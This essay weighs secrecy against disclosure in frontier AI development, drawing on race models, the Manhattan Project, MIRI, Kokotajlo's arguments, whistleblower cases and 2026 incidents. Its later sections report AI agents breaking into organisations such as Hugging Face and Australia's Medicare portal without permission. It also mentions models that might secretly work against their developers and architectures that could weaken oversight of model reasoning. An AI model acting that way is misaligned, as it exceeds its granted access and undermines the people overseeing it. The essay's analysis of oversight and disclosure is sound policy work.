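People who argue for secrecy usually cite the result that it is always safest when no team knows any team's abilities, including its own. But secrecy can't stop a company from learning its own abilities. In 2013 Armstrong and his colleagues thought teams were close to knowing this little, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Today's companies test their models constantly, although they still don't know how far they are from AGI.

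The realistic choice is between the last two columns, and secrecy is sometimes the more dangerous of the two. When teams know only their own skill, a weak team cuts back on safety without knowing that its rival is just as weak. When skills are public, the danger comes from close races. Secrecy is safer in the rows where skill matters most, but in the first row it raises the chance of disaster from 42 per cent to 56 per cent.

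A later model weakens the argument further. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the better-placed team always wins once skills are public, so teams that are far behind give up. In the game that Roussel and colleagues published in 2026, luck also affects who wins, and a country far behind can still gain by racing against a leader that pauses. Publishing a large lead may therefore do less to calm a race than the older model implies.

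Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust and make an agreement harder to reach. In their model, lower enmity always reduces the danger, whatever the teams know, and they suggest that teams could lower it by sharing discoveries or merging. Two bitter rivals in the model have some reason to hide their exact progress from each other. But the model doesn't include the public, so we can't use it to judge whether rivals should hide the danger from everyone else.

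### The most optimistic party decides

Secrets are hard to keep when many people can reveal them. Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each take an action alone, the one that views it most favourably decides for all of them, so the action happens too often.

Suppose ten groups have found the same dangerous technique, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publishing is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A group that stays silent can still publish later, but publication can't be undone.

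The groups can lower this risk by consulting one another. If they agree that nobody will publish until at least two of them think it safe, the chance of a mistake falls to 26 per cent. If six must agree, it falls to about one in 7,000. These figures assume that the groups make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same faulty evidence and always err together, the chance is 10 per cent under any of these rules. A group that consults the others must also tell them about the technique, so it cannot keep the technique completely secret.

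The same reasoning can favour disclosure when the public badly needs a piece of information, because many people are able to reveal it. Even if each of ten groups has a 70 per cent chance of wrongly staying silent, the chance that all ten do so is under 3 per cent. The curse also applies to building AI. If ten companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging that their next model is safe to train, the chance that at least one goes ahead is again 65 per cent. The curse gives people a strong reason to consult others before publishing a dangerous method, but little reason to keep quiet about being afraid.

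### Weights and methods can leak

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights because, unlike a speech about the risks of AI, they give whoever obtains them the dangerous capability itself. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to carry out requests it used to refuse, and the developer can't recall the copy.

Research methods are harder to classify. A company that explains which approach made its model better at research saves its rivals from repeating the experiments that failed. So a detailed report to the public on what a company's internal models can do will probably help competitors a little. A company can reduce that help by sharing its methods only with regulators or a few outside researchers and publishing only its conclusions about the risk.

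Bostrom suggests that the side that leads in weapons technology may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret, and that its secrets may leak faster as the gap widens. If so, inventing new generations sooner would not extend its lead, and would bring both sides more quickly to the most destructive weapons.

Suppose an AI company is four years from a dangerous level of capability, and its closest rival copies each advance after six months. If the company doubles its speed, it gets there in two years with the rival still six months behind, and the world has two fewer years to prepare. Bostrom writes that a leader in that position may want to advance "at the slowest possible pace" that keeps an acceptable lead. So a company that says its secrets are easy to steal has given a reason to slow down as well as to guard them better.

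He also warns that secrecy rules have often served the people who run them. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that insiders gain power and status from access to secrets and so tend to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz argued that, at least in peacetime, a country that is open about its technology ends up militarily stronger than a secretive one. His argument would be hard to accept for model weights, but it's a good reason to let outsiders check a company's claims about what must stay secret.

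### Szilárd and the silence of the journals

Physicists tried to withhold dangerous results before the Second World War. Leo Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Szilárd saw that if each split released extra neutrons, these could split more atoms and perhaps make a bomb possible. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, not to publish if he found such neutrons.

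Szilárd and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, found the neutrons and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Joliot-Curie refused to do the same, replying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because the American press already knew of related work. His group published in March, and in April it reported that each split released about 3.5 neutrons on average. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about the possibility of nuclear energy and explosives. One group out of a handful was enough to defeat the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

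The second attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940, with Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee that reviewed American journals' papers on uranium and held back the sensitive ones. Szilárd also persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite in early 1941 and concluded that graphite absorbed too many. The German project relied instead on scarce heavy water from Norway, and Allied saboteurs attacked the supply.

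Fermi's figure might have alerted the Germans to Bothe's mistake, so this case is the best evidence that withholding a result slowed a rival. It isn't conclusive, because at least one other German physicist suspected impurities, and the army seems to have judged that pure enough graphite would cost too much.

The silence also revealed that there was something to hide. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits by itself. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too.

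Flerov's letter probably wasn't decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in the autumn of 1941. Stalin approved a small programme in September 1942. The Manhattan Project later kept its work from the public and nearly all of Congress, but not from Soviet intelligence. Secrecy may have delayed Germany, but it did much less to delay the Soviet Union, which had good spies and could also draw conclusions from the absence of published research.

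AI companies already publish little about their best methods, so further silence about those would reveal less than the physicists' silence did. But rivals would probably notice if a company suddenly stopped announcing its test scores, and they could also watch its data centres grow.

### MIRI closes its research, then campaigns in public

MIRI has been on both sides of this argument. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI was trying to reduce basic confusion about alignment, which it compared to the stage at which Michael Faraday was filling notebooks on electricity and James Clerk Maxwell had not yet put the subject into equations. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives several reasons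 for the policy:

- Its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and writing them up took time from research.
- An insight into alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and it could take years to find out.
- Researchers said they thought more freely in closed sessions, because they didn't have to work out whether an idea was dangerous before sharing it with colleagues.

The second reason is that MIRI did not know whether its discoveries would be safe to share. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors in a computation. It makes the answer more reliable but no faster, so its inventor can safely tell everyone. Or they might resemble probability theory, which can't sort photographs by itself but was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can. MIRI added that this mattered less if AGI was near, since its ideas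 would then have little time to influence how people built it.

MIRI's secrecy policy made it harder to work with researchers elsewhere, which MIRI called "a real cost". Outsiders also had little way to judge whether the work was going well. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research effort it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Secrecy may not have been to blame, since alignment is hard and open research hadn't solved it either, but it gave other researchers less chance to spot mistakes or build on promising work.

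In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says it had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI for a very long time. The public reaction to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's warnings had surprised its staff. His article in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum that year by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. In May 2024, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy that aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide.

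MIRI could campaign publicly for a halt without giving up its reasons for withholding research. Its 2018 policy covered technical results that might help someone build AI, while the campaign spread the belief that building it would be disastrous. A campaign for a worldwide halt has to be public to succeed, and by 2023 the companies already thought AGI might be possible.

MIRI's staff did not all agree with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a researcher there, thought research remained MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She expected more from technical evidence aimed at government advisers and AI companies than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Readers of the announcement worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment soon appeared to be going well. A staff member replied that MIRI also used other arguments, and wanted to keep saying alignment was hard because it believed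 this.

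## What are the arguments for telling the public?

MIRI publicised its fears but kept the right to withhold its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wants companies to disclose much more than their fears. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he argues that the public should know what a company's best systems can do, even while the company uses them only in-house.

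### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo sees a good chance that somebody will train AGI before 2030. He expects the following to happen unless companies or governments change course:

1. The company hides its AGI for months. Kokotajlo guessed that the public was already learning of new frontier capabilities three to nine months after they first existed. Leaders will want a longer gap because they fear a public backlash, harder competition and being shut down. Secrecy will also become easier, since a company with AGI needs fewer people to do its research.
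2. The leaders tell the White House. If they kept the president in the dark, a whistleblower might persuade him to close the project. If he already knows, he is more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor.
3. A few dozen people check whether the system is safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials decides which of their worries to act on.
4. These people probably make a mistake. Some flaws lead a system to stop people from noticing or correcting them. One such flaw could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its makers and has wide access, and hurried development will probably produce several.
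5. If they make no mistake, they hold unprecedented power. They could use AGI to take over the government, or just to protect themselves from prosecution for risks they took earlier.
6. Foreign rivals find out anyway. Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and Kokotajlo expects China's leaders to learn of a secret AGI project too.

So secrecy would mostly exclude people who might have spotted a mistake or objected to the concentration of power. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, based less on calculation and more on speculation. In one of his examples, the project's leaders must decide whether to spend time and money on a redesign that would let people follow the system's thoughts.

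He used to believe that openness was bad for humanity because it would feed a race, and the winner would be whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. He had also thought of openness as a single scale with published model weights at one end, and overlooked the option of telling the public what a model can do while keeping the model itself away from terrorists. And he had hoped that good people would reach AGI first, but he now expects even good people to be tempted to abuse that much power. He says he isn't confident in any of this.

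### Where the argument is weakest

Companies have been only slightly more open than the first step predicts. Anthropic described Mythos before releasing it, and OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability in advance. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's November 2026 assessment revealed three unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic had finished training one of them in July, so at least three months passed before the public heard of it.

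That delay affected the public argument over whether AI progress had sped up. METR found that, on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. When Amodei wrote in September that AI was advancing drastically faster, outsiders could not check this against Anthropic's unreleased models.

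The benefit of extra scrutiny is plausible but uncertain. Kokotajlo thinks disclosure could bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for misalignment. If each competent team had a 10 per cent chance of noticing a hidden flaw, three teams working independently would have a 27 per cent chance of finding it, and thirty would have a 96 per cent chance. The gain is much smaller if all the teams use the same tests and miss the same flaws. As Kokotajlo concedes, the same few people would still make the decisions, so scrutiny helps only if they act on the findings or somebody can compel them to.

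His prediction of a mistake also depends on alignment being hard. If Amodei is right that careful developers can make the risk very small, the fourth step is much weaker, but the fifth is stronger because a system that reliably obeys its owners gives them more power.

The comparison with Stalin is the easiest step in this argument to dispute. The Soviet Union had excellent spies, and the same secrecy apparently did slow Germany. Many of an American AI company's rivals are other American companies and developers of open-weight models, and these rivals have no intelligence service to uncover what is withheld. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, used this argument to defend the heavy redactions in METR's assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that revealing what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing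 out a roadmap for others to go faster".

McCandlish has a good reason to withhold the causes of the speed-up, but he disclosed the speed-up itself. Most of what Kokotajlo wants published, such as test scores and arguments about safety, is closer to the speed-up than to its causes. His most ambitious proposal, to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to the models a company uses internally, is riskier. A rival who got in could train a cheaper model on the answers, and if that rival published its weights, anyone could run the copy without safeguards. Kokotajlo would have companies monitor the access heavily, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

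### Consent

Even if keeping quiet were safe, it might wrong the people who aren't told. A doctor who tries a dangerous treatment on patients without telling them does something wrong even if they all recover. Some people who build frontier AI believe it has at least a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and nearly everyone they put at risk has had no chance to refuse.

AI developers can't get consent from everyone their work affects, as doctors do from each patient. If each of eight billion people had a veto, nobody could build AGI, and nobody could delay it either, since delay also leads to deaths. Seeking the consent of societies, through elections and laws, is more workable. Amodei accepts something like this when he writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. Voters and legislators can't exercise that say if they don't know what the developers know about the danger.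 The public therefore has a claim to information about risk estimates, capabilities and incidents, but not to model weights, because people can judge a risk without having the means to cause it.

### Common knowledge

Disclosure also affects whether rivals can hold back together. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two governments can both fear AI and still race because their fear isn't common knowledge.

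In the stag hunt where America and China would each lose 450 points from a loss of control, a country that thinks its rival will pause with probability *p* expects 50*p* − 37(1 − *p*) points from pausing and 14*p* − 25(1 − *p*) from racing. Pausing is better when *p* is above 25 per cent.

Suppose both governments are afraid but neither has said so. Washington sees no sign of fear in Beijing, puts *p* at 10 per cent and races, and Beijing reasons the same way. If a spy tells Washington that Beijing is afraid, Washington may still race. Beijing still thinks Washington is unafraid and will race, so Washington should expect Beijing to race as well. A public statement can end the deadlock because each government hears it and knows the other has heard it.

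But rivals have reason to doubt a warning. In this game, America does better if China pauses, whether or not America pauses too, so it would have a reason to stress the danger even if it secretly meant to race. Rivals will trust a disclosure more if the speaker gives something up by making it or if an outsider can check it.

### Is it dishonest to ask for less than you want?

Many people who want AI development to stop have campaigned for something milder. In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture and had publicly called for a halt, attacked them in a post written with Gabe on the Effective Altruism Forum. Leahy and Gabe had met people who thought a halt would be ideal but unachievable, and who therefore endorsed "responsible scaling policies", AI companies' conditional promises, without saying that they would prefer a halt. Leahy and Gabe count hiding a belief as lying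 if it predictably leads others to believe something false.

They also thought silence was bad strategy. They had often heard that they were a minority even among people worried about AI, and that there was an acceptable way to keep building more powerful models. If everyone who privately favoured a halt had said so, the position would have looked less extreme and speaking up would have been easier for each of them. Leahy and Gabe called Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, "the loudest silence".

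In the most popular reply, a commenter compared AI policy to the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference elsewhere. An animal-welfare campaigner added that other social movements would have achieved little without compromise. Another reader asked whether most people at the criticised organisations actually wanted a halt. If they didn't, treating their silence as concealment would mean accusing them of lying when they simply disagreed.

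Christiano's own example supports the reply. The same day, he published a post saying that a unified world could reduce the risk with a global, enforced pause, and that responsible scaling policies were worth having in the world as it was. By November 2026 he was more alarmed. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says that developers should probably slow down now, and that if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even.

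A tactful answer to a direct question becomes deceitful when it misleads the person asking. One commenter thought Altman had come close to this before the US Senate in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark about the threat from superhuman machine intelligence, then asked about jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. When asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world. He was hardly concealing his belief, since Blumenthal had just read it out and Altman signed the statement on extinction two weeks later. But he passed up a chance to explain the danger to people who could have legislated against it.

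Leahy and Gabe are right that people should state their real view when it matters, but they are wrong to call supporting a compromise a lie. Anyone who supports one can satisfy both sides by adding, "I would prefer a halt, and I support this rule because it is the most I think we can get."

### Insiders who speak

Employees know things that outsiders can't find out, and they can lose their careers for giving a warning. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and tolerate open criticism. They also wanted companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They said ordinary whistleblower law protected them poorly because it deals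 mainly with illegal conduct, and most of what they feared was legal.

Kokotajlo was one of the signatories. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that people had already earned. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a similar warning. It revealed no trade secret, and it was more believable because he gave up his job. But someone who has resigned can no longer report on what happens inside the company.

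It can be hard to tell a warning from a leak, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers at the start of October shows. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff looked at the researchers' phones and saw that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear.

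Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denies leaking the company's intellectual property. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

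OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. It also says, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that it found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. All three had criticised the industry publicly while they worked at OpenAI. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent, and another in which Korbak said he was glad to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. This gives OpenAI's account some support, but outsiders can't test it while the company won't say what the researchers disclosed. Meanwhile, other employees have to guess what they are allowed to say, and the cautious ones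 will say less.

The law now protects some warnings about danger as well as illegality. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only staff who assess or manage such risks, and only reports to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities, so it doesn't cover reports to a journalist or to a non-profit such as METR.

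US federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. This would cover a report that a company had misled investors about a danger, but not a report only that the danger exists. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can also protect someone who goes to the press if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

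### Between secrecy and full openness

Companies can tell others enough to judge a system's danger without telling them enough to copy it. Companies can do this in several ways, each of which informs different people.

| Measure | Who learns | What they learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published capabilities | Everyone, including rivals | How well unreleased models score on tests | How the company achieved the scores |
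| Public safety case | Everyone | Why the company thinks a system is safe | Confidential evidence |
| Access for outside researchers | Approved researchers | How an internal model behaves | Weights and training methods |
| Risk report | Everyone, with a fuller version for reviewers | The company's own estimate of the danger | Whatever the company redacts |
| Incident-reporting duty | A government agency | What went wrong, soon after it happened | Most details, from the public |
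| Embedded evaluator | A few outsiders | Much of what employees know | Whatever the contract excludes |

Kokotajlo would combine the first three. Once its models reached a set score, a company would keep a public list of its best internal results. It would publish a safety case, invite comments and let employees criticise the case online without asking permission. Nobody has tried this at the scale he has in mind. The nearest attempt was a pilot in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

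Mandatory incident reporting reaches the fewest people but doesn't rely on developers' goodwill. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public gets only an anonymised yearly summary.

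Anyone can read a public risk report, but readers need help to judge it. METR (2026) reviewed the part about automated research in Anthropic's February report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions made it weak evidence about the risk.

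Anthropic's August report shows what a public version can leave out. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate on the central estimate, but it would have left a reader less worried than Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

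### Have the companies kept their promise to evaluators?

Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in September 2026, and Altman promised to match it. Amodei said the evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Their companies have since offered very different terms.

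| Arrangement | Access | Limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot with METR and Redwood, July to August | Internal code, documents and some staff, for one researcher from each group | Escorted visits, with devices that stayed on site | A broad summary; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| Anthropic with METR, from October | Hardware, office space and internal systems for six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto over findings; METR may publicly question redactions |
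| OpenAI with four assessors, from November | Selected models, code, data and staff, depending on the project | Short projects with an agreed scope | Varies by assessor |

Under the pilot's terms, OpenAI received a 61-page report that the public will not see, according to Soni and Mehraj in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic's terms are the closest to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that METR's team has roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

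Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the arrangement by arguing that some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so a few trusted outsiders should see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust the outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much trust this can require. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That project began before the September pledge, so it is weak evidence of how the newer terms will work.

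The exclusion of model architecture may be the most serious gap. Developers can currently read much of what a model writes to itself as it works through a problem, and this is one of their best ways to catch bad behaviour. The researchers OpenAI fired had warned colleagues about new designs that might be more capable but harder to understand. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may not learn of such a change until monitoring has got worse.

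OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes them as follows:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a smaller task than the broad survey it had proposed.
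- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Zvi welcomes the work but says it falls well short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, they can speak only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge when it announced them. It may still expand the agreements, since it calls this a first phase and has discussed further projects with METR and Transluce.

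Independence is a problem at both companies because each chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but it also pays Accenture and already runs a joint business with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, but the terms of such interviews can restrict what the public learns from them. Under its contract with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. So if an employee tells Apollo about a danger, the public may never learn what it was.

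## Does secrecy cause a backlash when it comes out?

Through their contracts with evaluators, OpenAI and Anthropic still control much of what the public learns. One argument for telling people more is that secrets tend to come out, and when they do, the public will be angrier and governments harsher than if the company had spoken up at once. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide it partly because they fear a backlash, but if the argument for telling people more is right, hiding it would make the backlash worse.

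If an AI company's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, some people will be angry even if the company admits it the same day. The claim is that hiding the break-in, if somebody finds out, adds substantially to that anger and to the severity of any new rules. A fair test compares a hidden event with a similar one that the company reported promptly, because people might have been just as angry about the hidden event if the company had disclosed it. The test also has to distinguish events the company hid from events it hadn't noticed.

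### Why concealment might make things worse

A company that hides a break-in adds a second wrong to it, because the victims can't protect themselves. Once the secret comes out, people find the company's next assurance harder to believe and start to wonder what else it is hiding. They have some reason to, because if only one hidden incident in ten ever comes out, each one that does suggests about nine more. Lawmakers who learn of a danger late may write rules in a hurry, under pressure from angry voters and with few facts.

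The claim that secrecy causes a backlash would be doubtful if, after similarly severe events, officials treated companies that confessed as harshly as companies that were caught. It would also be doubtful if officials complained about the damage but not the delay, or if their inquiries began before the secret came out.

Some secrets cause little anger when they come out. Kokotajlo writes in the AI Futures Project's essay that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. The project succeeded, Japan surrendered within days of the public learning about the bomb, and few people wanted to punish anyone over the secrecy. A secret AI project that had just cured a disease might be received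 similarly. Backlash is more plausible when the secret is an accident or a danger than when it is a success.

### Five disclosures

In 2026 several companies' AI agents got into other organisations' computers without permission, usually during training or testing. The cases in the table became public in different ways.

| Case | Event | Disclosure | Who disclosed it | Delay | Official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
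| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim, then OpenAI | 3 days; 8 days for OpenAI's role | A US consumer-protection inquiry, already begun, gathered pace |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | The same inquiry demanded documents |
| Meta | By early August | 5 August | Meta | Unclear | No separate inquiry known |
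| Google | May | September | The press; Google then confirmed it | About 4 months | No separate inquiry known |
| OpenAI and Medicare, Australia | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Government told 10 September; public told 24 September | OpenAI told an agency; the prime minister told the public | 83 days; 97 days for the public | Taskforce, forensic investigation, parliamentary hearing on 6 October |

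The length of the delay doesn't explain the reactions. Anthropic's earliest break-ins stayed out of the news for at least as long as OpenAI took to tell the Australian government about Medicare, but OpenAI, not Anthropic, had to send an executive to Australia to apologise.

### Why Australia was angry

The Medicare case is the best evidence for the backlash claim. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics on Australia's national health insurance scheme, and read some files that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. He also objected that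 it had done so by emailing a public inbox for tip-offs about security flaws. He set up a taskforce and asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the police.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. In Australian dates, 97 days passed between the break-in and Albanese's announcement:

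- For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell the Australian government.
- For the last 14 days, the government had OpenAI's email and the public did not know. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

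The middle period was the only one in which OpenAI concealed what had happened. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

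The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The government therefore had its own reasons to control the timing, though it spent part of the two weeks confirming that the flaw was real.

Prompt notice would not have spared OpenAI all criticism, because Albanese called the intrusion itself "obviously unacceptable". Other circumstances also made a strong reaction likely. The government was already preparing national standards for AI. Albanese made his announcement in New York in a week when he was urging the United Nations to rein in AI, as FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* points out. Australians were wary of AI before they heard of the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) cites an August survey in which 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an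 opportunity.

Still, officials who played down the damage complained explicitly about the delay, which is hard to explain without some *B*. The evidence that concealment led to harsher measures is much weaker. The proposal that most directly addresses the delay is a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome. Australia has not rushed either, since the government plans to introduce its AI safety law in 2027.

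### Would silence have been cheaper?

At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. In that case, OpenAI could have avoided the hearing, the apology and the headlines by saying nothing.

Let *p* be the chance that a hidden incident comes out, *R* the reaction to the incident itself, and *B* the extra anger at the company for hiding it. A company that confesses faces *R*, while a company that hides the incident faces an expected reaction of *p* × (*R* + *B*). Confessing therefore leads to a smaller expected reaction only if *B* is larger than *R* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. If half of all hidden incidents come out, the extra anger has to be larger than the original reaction. If one in ten comes out, it has to be more than nine times as large.

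So even if secrecy does cause a backlash when it comes out, a selfish company may have little reason to be honest. This is one reason to make incident reports compulsory, since a penalty for hiding incidents adds to *B*. The chance of discovery also rises once people are looking. After the Hugging Face attack, victims and journalists had reason to check old logs for AI agents, and companies' employees had reason to talk. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and said it was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing past runs. It may have expected much of this to come out anyway, or it may have thought the victims had a right to know.

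### Those who confessed and those who were caught

Getting caught doesn't seem to have been the main factor in how the five were treated. Google confirmed the May event only after a press report, yet no official inquiry into Google alone seems to have followed. Anthropic and Meta, which made their own disclosures, don't seem to have been treated much better.

The Hugging Face attack is a poor test of whether secrecy causes a backlash, because OpenAI hadn't realised that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Five days later OpenAI said that they were, and Axios reports that it also revealed that the agents had broken into a second company, Modal Labs.

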